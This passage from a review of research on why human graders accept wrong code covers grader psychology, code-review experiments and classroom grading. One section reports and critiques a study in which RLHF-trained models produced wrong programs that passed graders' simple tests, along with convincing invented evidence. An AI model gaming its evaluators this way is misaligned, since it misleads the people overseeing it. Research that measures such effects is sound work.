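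A related experiment suggests why familiar faults may be easier to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters and inserted extra trials with known targets, with feedback on their answers. This reduced misses, but mainly for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that people directed their attention towards features of that letter and looked at no more items than before. If graders search in a similar way, experience with common bugs will raise r much more for those bugs than for unusual ones.

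### Seeing the fault and accepting anyway

Some graders may notice a fault but decide that the solution deserves to pass, as in the Java exam described earlier. The middle category in LMR-BENCH encourages this. Yan and colleagues also observe that the human graders paid more attention to overall reasoning than the LLM judge did. This is consistent with graders giving credit for intent, but equally consistent with their missing the details. A list of the faults they noticed would distinguish the two explanations, but Yan and colleagues don't report one.

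Rejection can also cost the grader more than acceptance. Someone who rejects a solution may have to identify the fault, explain it and defend the decision if a colleague disagrees, whereas "looks correct" is quick to write and rarely draws a challenge. Suppose that a right verdict is worth 1 to the grader, a wrong one 0, and that rejecting takes an effort of k. If p is the chance that the solution is correct, accepting is worth p and rejecting is worth (1 − p) − k, so the grader does better to accept when

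p ≥ (1 − k) / 2

The threshold is 50% with no extra effort and 40% with k = 0.2. If 40% of solutions are correct, a grader with k = 0.2 would do equally well by accepting or rejecting all of them unread.

Beck and colleagues tested part of this by requiring half their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected less often, accepting more wrong suggestions but also more correct ones. They were no less accurate overall, getting 68% right against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, although it was only £0.75.

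The experiment didn't involve a dispute over a verdict, so it didn't test whether fear of being contradicted makes graders lenient. The LMR-BENCH graders also had to justify every verdict, including acceptances, which should have made the effort of accepting and rejecting more even. But a grader has to find a specific fault to justify a rejection, and one who merely suspects a fault may not be able to find it in ten minutes.

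### Why departing from the instructions could help a wrong solution

The fault-search model may explain why graders were, in Yan and colleagues' impression, especially generous to code that didn't fully follow the instructions. When a solution has the expected form, a grader can compare it with the reference solution step by step and look closely wherever the two differ. If only two lines differ and one of them is wrong, the grader will find the fault quickly.

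The checklist stops working once a solution takes a different form from the reference. The solution may split a calculation differently, store results in another order or leave out a step the instructions asked for. Thirty lines might now differ from the reference with only one of them wrong, so a difference is only weak evidence of a fault. The grader has to work out what the whole program does and whether it would always give the right result. That takes longer, so r falls and the grader misses more faults in the ten minutes. The preference-loss code described earlier is a mild case of this.

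This explanation assumes that the LMR-BENCH graders had a reference solution, or at least a clear idea of one, but it is unknown whether they did. It also assumes that they didn't treat a departure from that solution as grounds for rejection, since a grader who did would judge the same code harshly.

### The case for expecting severity instead

There are good reasons to expect graders to reject correct work when it is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar code is harder to read, and the fluency experiments suggest that this makes it seem less true. A grader who expects most AI solutions to fail will guess "wrong" when unsure. A grader who treats the reference solution as the only acceptable form will reject anything that looks different, as the LMR-BENCH judge sometimes seemed to do.

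In one table used by Beck and colleagues, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. In the same experiment, people accepted 69% of the wrong figures that required conceptual knowledge to detect. The first result comes from only one table, but it suggests that lack of knowledge doesn't consistently lead people to accept or reject answers. People without the relevant concept may just go by whether the answer looks right.

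### Predictions about time, expertise and confidence

Most of these theories come from other tasks, so many of the predictions below are extensions to grading that the original researchers didn't make.

| Explanation | Less time per solution | More expertise | Confidence in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault search | More wrong code accepted, no change for correct code | Less wrong code accepted, if the grader knows that kind of code | Low if graders know their search is weak, otherwise high |
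| Easy reading | Readable code accepted more often, right or wrong | Unclear, since experts read more easily but have better evidence | High |
| Automatic belief | More of everything accepted, even with an "unsure" option | Little difference in a hurried reading | High |
| Informed guessing | Verdicts move towards what the grader expects | Fewer and better guesses | Low |
| Automation bias | More reliance on passing tests | Helps only if the grader checks independently | High until something visibly fails |
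| Rare faults | Little effect | Little effect | High, since most acceptances are right |
| Credit for intent | Little effect once the grader has seen the fault | Unclear | High, and the grader can name the fault |
| Cost of rejecting | More accepted, if rejections take time to write up | Less accepted, since experts can justify a rejection faster | Low |
| Suspicion of the unfamiliar | More correct code rejected | Less correct code rejected | Low |

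The "little effect" entries for rare faults come from Caruso and colleagues, who found that neither time limits nor professional experience reliably affected the shift.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results on expertise favour the fault-search theory. Beginners caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so programming skill seemed to help, rather than practice with the tool.

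After adjusting for other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures, as the simple fault-search model predicts, but also rejected more correct ones, which the model doesn't allow for. Longer searches may turn up imaginary faults as well as real ones, or cautious people may both take longer and reject more.

Theories in which graders know they are unsure don't easily explain why graders report high confidence in wrong verdicts. In the coding-agent study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 hidden defects they failed to resolve. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the same pattern among 86 Python programmers who judged assertions, which are lines stating what must be true at a given point in a program. They were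 right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both. People who were knowingly guessing, or accepting against their better judgement to save effort, should have been less confident, unless committing to a verdict made them more confident in it afterwards.

Graders seem to have some idea of how thoroughly they checked. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught one hidden defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they caught. The fault-search theory can explain both findings if people notice how much checking they have done but underestimate how much the code needed.

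## Controlled experiments with programs known to be wrong

To measure a false acceptance rate directly, researchers need code that a trustworthy test has already shown to be wrong. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

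Wen and colleagues suspected that RLHF teaches models to seem correct without being correct. Even if they were wrong about RLHF, their experiment is informative about leniency, because the same ten people graded two sets of wrong programs, one from before training and one from after, without knowing which was which.

### How Wen and colleagues set up the programming test

The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming exercises. Each has a reference solution and, on average, 34 unit tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, a much stricter standard than the roughly three tests per task in LMR-BENCH. The programs came from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model that Wen and colleagues had first trained to imitate the benchmark's solutions.

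The researchers didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human grading with a rule. In a pilot study, graders had mostly written a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and had avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often.

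This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as another human did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between humans. The full set of tests correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49, so the graders' verdicts were more closely related to whether a program passed two easy tests than to whether it was correct.

For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Each graded ten practice programs, and the researchers then removed anyone who had cheated, for example by submitting chatbot-style answers, or had been very careless. The ten who remained had ten minutes per program. They could write their own test inputs and run the code, but the interface stopped them from copying it into a chatbot. They graded programs from both models for 250 problems, and nobody saw the same problem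 twice.

Graders chose one of five answers, from certain that the program was wrong to certain that it was correct, and the payment depended on their confidence:

| Grader's answer | Paid if right | Paid if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Graders always earned the most on average by claiming certainty, even when they were purely guessing. If p is the chance that a verdict is right, claiming certainty earned an average of 1 + 8p dollars and claiming 75% confidence earned 2 + 2p, which for a pure guess is $5 against $3. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. Graders had no financial reason to be lenient, because a right rejection paid as much as a right acceptance. "Unsure" counted as a rejection, which if anything lowered the false acceptance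 rates.

### More errors, with no less effort

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that contradict the gold label | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The share of programs that graders approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although the share that were correct barely rose. Graders were no less careful with the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. Yet nine of the ten graders made more errors on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

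The false acceptance rates cover only problems that both models got wrong, so that neither model's programs came from easier problems. The sampling plan implies roughly 100 such problems, so the increase is about 18 extra acceptances. If every verdict were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 5 to 32 percentage points. The verdicts came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. When Wen and colleagues compared each grader's error rates for the two models, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

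The published figures also help to show whether the graders became more generous or simply missed more faults. Approvals consist of correct programs that graders accepted and wrong programs that they accepted. Errors consist of correct programs that they rejected and wrong programs that they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the wrong programs, so if q is the share of programs that are correct and H the share of those that graders accept,

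approval rate − error rate = q(2H − 1)

The approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the graders' error rate by 14.4, so the difference between them hardly changed. That difference depends only on the share of programs that were correct, which also hardly changed, and on how often graders accepted correct programs, which must therefore have stayed about the same. Graders accepted wrong programs much more often but correct ones about as often as before, which suggests that they missed faults rather than lowered their standards.

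The graders don't seem to have been especially generous before the model was trained either. Other researchers later checked the code and found that the untrained model solved about 35% of the problems. If the false acceptance rate of 29.6% applied to all of its wrong programs, the graders must have rejected about a third of its correct ones to reach an overall error rate of 31.3%. That puts their criterion close to neutral, with discrimination (d′) of about 0.9. After training, discrimination was about half that or less. These figures are rough, but they suggest that graders with no marked bias towards acceptance can still accept nearly half of the wrong programs they see.

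### Why simple tests failed

The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a grader's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. In one case, a grader was 100% confident in a program that passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for that problem. If the grader had drawn four tests at random from the benchmark, the chance of the program passing all four would have been about 0.268⁴, or one in 200. But people tend to choose small, ordinary inputs, which a partly correct program is most likely to handle.

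Extra tests therefore help much less than one would expect from their number. If a program handles all short lists correctly but fails on long ones, a grader who tries twenty short lists learns nothing new after the first few, though each passed test may still make the grader more confident.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In another example, the untrained model had put its main logic in a helper function, where the grader could easily see the mistake. The trained model had used nested loops and conditions instead, and the grader turned to testing. The program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

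As another shortcut, graders looked for code likely to fail at the edges of its input. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous customers without making sure that there were any, and the grader quickly spotted this. The trained model's program was wrong but lacked that obvious warning sign. The grader wrote five tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

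In terms of the fault-search model described earlier, training lowered the rate at which graders found faults by removing the kinds they knew how to look for and leaving others that their tests rarely reached.

### The question-answering test and a dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues also tested RLHF on questions about long passages of text. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 graders had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After RLHF with a reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and graders were wrong 58.5% of the time overall, which is worse than chance. With a reward model built from general user preferences, the share accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models still invented evidence, as the untrained one had, but graders found it more convincing.

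Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward models never received the passage, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer was true. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer base model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

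The critics reran only the version with general user preferences and did not repeat the human grading. A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that cutting off long inputs is common, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Some graders do work that way, but this choice makes the experiment much less representative of RLHF in general.

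The programming test had a milder form of the same problem. The training code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). The limit may have led the model to write dense code that was hard to read. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect on programming.

The critique doesn't change the finding that ten people with Python experience accepted 47.9% of one set of wrong programs. It does weaken the claim that ordinary training produces such programs. So does the reward rule, which directly selected programs that pass easy tests. When Wen and colleagues instead required the model to pass all the tests to earn a reward, correctness improved and the false acceptance rate rose much less.

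The models were also small, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Current models may make fewer and different mistakes, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to how often people accept wrong code from them. There is less reason to expect that the graders' habit of testing with a few simple inputs has changed.

Wen and colleagues could not determine how much readability mattered on its own, because the trained model's programs differed from the untrained model's in several ways. Measuring its effect would require an experiment that varies only readability.

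### Varying complexity on purpose

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) came close to running this kind of experiment. They asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision in it. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code, and the researchers controlled for whether the revision was correct. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

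This supports the readability part of Wen and colleagues' explanation, with a much larger sample and without specially training a model. It also counts against the idea that people reject whatever is hard to read, at least for this kind of task. But accepting someone's suggested revision with one click is a lighter decision than grading a complete solution. Complexity also differs from unfamiliarity, since an experienced programmer may have seen many examples of a complicated method.

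Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found no such role for complexity when participants judged assertions about short Python functions. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this didn't explain why people judged them so much less accurately. The two findings are compatible, since most assertions were only a line or two long and complexity may have varied too little to matter. The researchers had not set out to vary it.

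### Wrong assertions that look right

The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues complements Wen and colleagues' because it did not involve training a model to satisfy graders. The researchers took 26 functions from a standard benchmark and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Older GPT models wrote all the assertions, and three of the researchers checked them independently. The 86 participants each judged about ten assertions without an AI tool, though most assertions came with a comment explaining them.

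The accuracy figures given earlier mean that participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Treating all the verdicts as if one grader had made them gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −0.33. This hypothetical grader discriminates poorly and leans towards acceptance. The average hides large differences between functions, as these five show:

| What the function does | Correct assertion accepted | Incorrect assertion accepted |
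|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether brackets can be made to match | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |

These are extreme cases, which Kaufman and colleagues picked for a follow-up study, and each percentage comes from only about 14 verdicts on average. But participants accepted nearly every assertion about shared elements and rejected nearly every one about brackets, and they could not tell correct assertions from incorrect ones in either case. A single figure for leniency would misdescribe both. Participants seem to have judged assertions by how plausible they looked, which can make people too strict as easily as too lenient.

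The incorrect assertion about shared elements checks a function that should return each shared element once, in order. The assertion builds its own list of shared elements to compare with the function's output, but doesn't remove repeats that come from the first input list. With inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right output is [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1], so it wrongly reports an error. The assertion was so convincing because it works on both examples in the function's documentation, neither of which has a repeated number in the first list. As with Wen and colleagues' graders, the obvious tests were the least likely to reveal the fault.

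Participants took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. For correct assertions, the time was about the same whichever verdict they gave. Participants often stopped early, whereas in the simple fault-search model a grader who finds nothing keeps looking until time runs out. Part of the 26-second difference may be time that participants spent confirming a fault they had already noticed.

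Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where these developers decided that an assertion was wrong, they worked through an input that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming an earlier doubt. Developers therefore mostly looked for counterexamples after becoming suspicious, so they could skip the most effective check when an assertion aroused no suspicion. Verdicts that involved intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

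Developers did better when they could compare an assertion with the documentation one condition at a time. For example, the incorrect assertion about three numbers left out the requirement that all three be whole numbers, and participants in the main experiment usually caught the error. This fits the earlier suggestion that graders struggle when a solution departs from the expected form.

Participants were no more accurate with a comment explaining the assertion than without one, even when the comment described it exactly. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. A tidy explanation next to a wrong solution could therefore make a grader's job harder.

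Programming experience made no detectable difference to accuracy either. This is hard to reconcile with Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent study, in which advanced programmers caught far more defects than beginners. General experience may help people test a working program more than it helps them follow a dense logical statement. Both studies may also have had too few people at the extremes of experience to measure the effect well.

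### Changing the stated author

If automation bias makes people accept code because a machine wrote it, they should accept identical code more often when it is labelled as AI-written. Singh and colleagues tested this by telling participants that the revision came from either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

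An earlier experiment, by Huang and colleagues in 2020, found that software engineers were less willing to accept changes labeled as machine-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of how developers review AI-written changes, describes that difference as small. It also cites a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that found developers checked code differently when they knew a language model had written it. So a label might change how people review code without changing their verdict.

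*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how reviewers read code. Its researchers took code that people had written before AI coding tools became common, added faults, and labelled some segments as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. As the title indicates, reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but gave it similar scrutiny. The extra time does not show that they found more faults.

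*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two or four planted bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was a beginner or a very senior engineer, and whether that person had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, so they may have had little reason to react to the label. Some may also have overlooked it, since it was in a short message accompanying the code.

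The engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior colleague had supposedly written it, but the differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Reviewers left about as many comments for senior authors as for junior ones, which might mean that they noticed similar problems but judged them more kindly. But Butler and colleagues analysed the number of comments, not whether the comments identified the planted bugs, so the result shows a bias in ratings but doesn't show that reviewers accepted wrong code more often.

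Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, evidently because finding faults unaided is hard or tedious, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. Automated help doesn't always solve this problem. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who started from an automated review identified no more of the planted issues than those who worked by hand. They found almost none beyond those the automated review had already listed.

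These experiments show that people miss faults in plausible code and that complexity makes this worse. None of them varied whether a grader had already seen a similar solution, so they don't show whether unfamiliarity has a separate effect.

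## Classroom grading and the effect of having seen a similar solution

In a large programming course, hundreds of students solve the same problem, and each grader marks many of their answers in a row. A few approaches are common, but many others appear only once or twice. One grader may therefore mark an odd-looking program right after a similar one, while another marks it without having seen anything like it. If experts have also marked some of the answers, researchers can check whether having seen a similar program makes a grader more accurate.

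In *SimGrade*, a paper from the 2021 Educational Data Mining conference, Johnson-Yu, Bowman and colleagues studied the grading of four exams from an introductory Python course. Across the exams, 199 graders marked 11,171 answers by 1,490 students. The grading software assigned answers at random and mixed in some that senior teaching assistants had already marked. Everyone grading a problem marked all of its pre-marked answers, so the researchers could compare each grader's marks with an expert's.

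### Measuring how alike two programs are

The researchers turned each program into a vector, a list of numbers. They stripped out comments, split the code into tokens (names, symbols and keywords) and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than five times across all answers to a problem. A standard method called Word2vec then gave each token a vector, so that tokens used in similar surroundings got similar vectors. A program's vector was the average of its tokens' vectors, and the similarity of two programs a and b was the cosine of the angle between them:

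similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Similarity scores ranged only from 0.80 to 1.00, partly because every answer began with the same supplied header. To test the measure, Johnson-Yu and colleagues generated artificial solutions with labels describing their structure and output. Across 499,019 pairs of programs, those with higher similarity scores shared more labels.

However, averaging discards the order of the tokens, so "a − b" and "b − a" get the same vector. If one program divides by β and another multiplies, as in the LMR-BENCH example, they differ in one token out of perhaps a hundred. The score is a reasonable guide to whether a grader has seen the general approach before, but one of two very similar programs may be right and the other wrong.

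### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar answers

For each pre-marked answer, the researchers took its highest similarity score with the three answers the grader had marked just before it. Grading error was lower when at least one of the three was similar. In a linear fit, similarity accounted for about 60% of the variation in error (R² = 0.605).

This is the most direct evidence available that familiarity matters, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that rare answers are harder to mark, whatever the grader saw before them. Comparing graders on the same answer could have settled this, because the same pre-marked answer reached different graders after different predecessors, but Johnson-Yu and colleagues report no such comparison. They also describe error as a grader's average over all the pre-marked answers that grader marked. If they plotted that average, the result links similarity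 to a grader's overall accuracy, which is less direct evidence about any particular answer.

The researchers do not report whether graders were too generous or too harsh with unfamiliar answers. They analyse absolute error, which treats a mark 10 points too high the same as one 10 points too low. For all the marks together, they write that "there is not systematic over/under-grading", with a root-mean-square error of 7.5 percentage points. They base this claim on an R² of 0.947 between graders' and experts' marks, but R² can't show it, because R² would be 1 even if every mark were exactly 10 points above the experts'. The errors may well have balanced out overall, as the researchers believe, but generosity towards unfamiliar answers could still have offset severity towards familiar ones.

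Larger grading errors can raise the false acceptance rate even if they are equally likely to raise or lower a score. Suppose the pass mark is 50, a wrong program deserves 40 and a right one deserves 60. If a grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the wrong program passes about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, it passes about 16%. The right program fails at the same rates, so if unfamiliar code makes errors larger in this way, it makes graders less accurate but no more lenient.

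### Putting similar answers together

Johnson-Yu and colleagues then asked how to arrange the work so that graders rarely meet a program unlike anything they have just seen. They compared these methods:

| Method | Answers each grader gets | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share | Random |
| Cluster | A group of similar programs | Random, or always moving to the most similar program left |
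| Snake | A random share | From a random start, always moving to the most similar program left |
| Petal | A slice of a map of all the programs | A loop, or always moving to the most similar program left |

The cluster method uses k-means, a standard procedure, to divide the programs into one group per grader. The petal method reduces each program's vector to two numbers, plots the programs on a flat map, and cuts the map into slices of equal angle, one per grader. All the graders start from the same program. In the loop version, a search looks for a short route through each slice and back to the start, so that a grader who finishes early can take over some of a colleague's answers without jumping to very different code.

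The researchers simulated ten people grading a six-problem exam taken by 444 students. Random assignment gave an average error of 10.2%. The best method grouped the programs into clusters and followed each program with the most similar one remaining, which reduced the average error to 2.7%.

No real grader used the new orders, though. The simulation calculated each error from the straight line fitted to the old exams, a method that assumes similarity improves accuracy, so an ordering with more similar neighbours had to produce smaller errors. The 10.2% baseline is also higher than expected, since the average absolute error can't exceed the root mean square, which was 7.5 points for real graders who also received answers at random. The two figures may come from different exams or different ways of calculating a percentage, but the simulated gain is not a good estimate of what a course would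 achieve.

In *Short Answer Grading*, Pado and Kiefer had twelve graders mark 491 written answers, each one to three sentences long, to questions about Java programming. For about half the questions, the graders saw the answers in random order. For the rest, software had sorted the answers by similarity to a reference answer, though the graders were not told this. Sorting helped them work faster on the slowest questions and did not reduce their agreement with the gold labels. Pado and Kiefer also describe a 2014 study by Brooks and colleagues, in which teachers graded three times as fast when software grouped similar answers, again with no loss of agreement.

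The simulation predicted that graders would be more accurate, but real graders only got faster. The answers were sentences rather than programs, and Pado and Kiefer's sorting doesn't always put similar answers together, because two answers can be equally unlike the reference and have nothing in common. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a better order alone would remove three quarters of grading errors.

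Clustering could also make a whole approach look better than it is, if one lenient grader marks all the programs that use it. The snake method avoids this because each grader still gets a random share.

### How far graders agree, even with themselves

The exam graders were fairly close to the experts on average. Messer and colleagues, in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, found much less consistency. They divided 28 graders into seven groups of four. Each grader marked 40 Java assignments in two batches, with separate grades for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

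Messer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for more than two graders and for grades on a scale:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers usually want an agreement score above 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The groups of graders averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for each of the other qualities. A score of 0.2 means that graders disagreed about correctness roughly 80% as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their grades among the assignments.

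A low alpha could come from stable differences in severity between graders. If one grader always gives 2 points less than another, and the assignments' true grades have a standard deviation of 1 point, alpha is about 0, even though both graders see the same differences in quality. This is fairly easy to correct by adding 2 points to the harsher grader's marks.

But a grader whose severity is stable should give the same work the same grade twice. Messer and colleagues tested this by putting one assignment in both batches. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades both times. On average, the two grades for correctness differed by 1.79 points, and those for each of the other three qualities differed by less than 1.6.

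Matching on all four grades is a demanding test, so the one-in-22 result is less bad than it sounds. A grader who had a 46% chance of repeating each grade, independently of the others, would repeat all four only about 4.5% of the time. The average differences are better evidence of inconsistency, but they don't show whether graders became stricter between batches or simply varied, and each grader had only one repeated assignment. Some graders may also have been consistently harsher than others. Statistical models of grader severity, covered in a later section, try to separate such differences from random variation, but adjusting for severity won't remove the variation within one person's grades.

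Graders can agree more closely than this. *Improving the Reliability of Grading Written Response Coding Questions* describes a course in which two people graded each exam question and a further review settled large differences. After the staff clarified the marking scheme for two troublesome questions and regraded them, agreement ranged from 0.892 to 0.967 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It fell to between 0.831 and 0.875 without the answers that scored zero, which are presumably easy to agree on.

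### When the unusual answer is right

Some of the best evidence on unfamiliar solutions comes from mathematics teaching, and it mostly shows teachers being too harsh. Wang and Cai, in *An Investigation of How Teachers Score Constructed-Response Mathematics Assessment Tasks*, asked 274 practising and trainee teachers in China and the United States to score 28 pupil answers from 0 to 4. Every answer used an appropriate method and reached a correct result or a reasonable estimate. The main comparison was between 59 Chinese primary teachers and 52 American middle-school teachers:

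| Type of answer | Chinese teachers | American teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algebra or arithmetic (10 answers) | 3.60 | 3.62 |
| Drawings or other concrete methods (8 answers) | 2.91 | 3.58 |
| Less common correct answer to the blocks problem (1 answer) | 2.97 | 2.23 |

Chinese and American teachers gave conventional answers almost the same score, and differed mainly on unconventional ones. One pupil, asked how many blocks a staircase of 20 steps needs, drew the staircase and counted all 210. Chinese teachers gave this answer 2.97 and American teachers gave it 3.62. In interviews, Chinese teachers explained that such methods don't find the general pattern, which they wanted pupils to learn. They understood the method but marked it down, so the difference is in standards, not in the ability to recognise correct work.

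The blocks problem is harder to explain that way. It asks for a number of blocks that leaves one over when grouped in twos, threes or fours. One pupil multiplied 2 × 3 × 4 and added 1 to get 25. Another added 1 to the smaller common multiple, 12, to get 13. Both answers are correct, but American teachers gave the pupil who answered 13 an average score of 3.21 and the pupil who answered 25 an average of 2.23. Nearly a third of them gave the pupil who answered 25 a 0 or 1. They may have thought that 13 was the only right answer, or that pupils should find the smallest one.

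Teachers seemed to give higher scores to the kind of work they knew well. The Chinese primary teachers, who taught the level of mathematics in the test, gave an average of 3.05 across all 28 answers. Secondary teachers, who had an average of 17 years' experience, gave 2.80, about the same as the two groups of trainees (2.80 and 2.73). This fits the theory that graders are suspicious of unfamiliar work. But Wang and Cai included no answers with a wrong result, so the primary teachers may have been generous to any answer. Their scores also varied the most from teacher to teacher, perhaps because they relied more on their own interpretations than on the scoring guide.

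In *The Interpretative Nature of Teachers' Assessment of Students' Mathematics*, Morgan and Watson examine more closely how an unusual method loses marks. Eleven experienced teachers in England thought aloud while assessing coursework. One task was to stack rods of increasing length and predict which rod would make the pile topple. A student called Steven had a formula that doubled the length of the bottom rod and added half of it, so a 100-unit rod gave 250. His second method was to take the result for a 10-unit rod, 25, and multiply it by 10. This works because the result is proportional to the length of the bottom rod.

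One teacher saw this and credited Steven with a good understanding of the problem. A second wasn't sure the method worked in general and suggested that Steven "may have guessed at a few and found one that works". A third admitted he didn't understand it and wanted a fuller explanation. The second and third teachers gave Steven less credit, although his method was valid.

Morgan and Watson found that teachers disagreed widely mainly when a student's work departed from the usual form. Teachers gave one piece of coursework grades from B to E on a scale from A to G, although all of them had trained with the same criteria. Morgan and Watson also cite earlier work suggesting that training can make the problem worse, because graders who learn to agree on what good work looks like may come to treat a creative approach as a defect.

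Other studies suggest the same. *Multiple Solutions to Problems in Mathematics Teaching* (Bingolbali, 2011) surveyed about 500 teachers and found that they did not value different solutions and had difficulty grading them. *The Impact of Preservice Teachers' Content Knowledge on Their Evaluation* (Van Dooren, Verschaffel and Onghena, 2002) found that trainee secondary teachers preferred algebra both when solving problems and when evaluating students' solutions. So experts may be less open to some methods because they know a better one.

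Comparing every answer with a reference answer doesn't solve this. Pado and Kiefer had software accept only answers that scored above 0.49 for similarity to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it classified 78% of answers correctly. Fully correct answers averaged only 0.54, so many of them must have been close to the cut-off or below it.

### From students' work to AI output

Teachers marked down a method they couldn't follow, while the LMR-BENCH graders reportedly accepted unfamiliar code, possibly because the two groups had different defaults. Students doing coursework have to demonstrate their understanding, so a teacher who can't follow the argument can withhold credit and ask for more explanation, as Steven's third teacher did. Someone judging whether a program works may feel that they need to find a fault before rejecting it. This explanation is a conjecture, since none of these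 studies varied the default.

Teachers may also give a struggling student the benefit of the doubt because marks affect the student's life, or encourage the use of algebra by taking marks off a correct solution that relies on a drawing. Neither motive applies to a language model's code, so how generous or severe teachers are is a poor guide to how graders will treat AI output. Graders of AI output are more likely to share teachers' difficulty in following an unfamiliar method, because that difficulty doesn't depend on who wrote the solution.

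Beginners also make different mistakes from models. A student's program may not run at all, or may stop halfway, so the fault is easy to see. Models more often produce complete, tidy programs with a fault in one detail, and a grader who has just seen a similar program may pay less attention to that detail. A grader who had caught the division by β in GPT-4o's loss function would know to check for it in o4-mini's, but one who had missed it might take the second function as confirmation that dividing was right. Grouping similar solutions could therefore make graders more consistent without making them more accurate.

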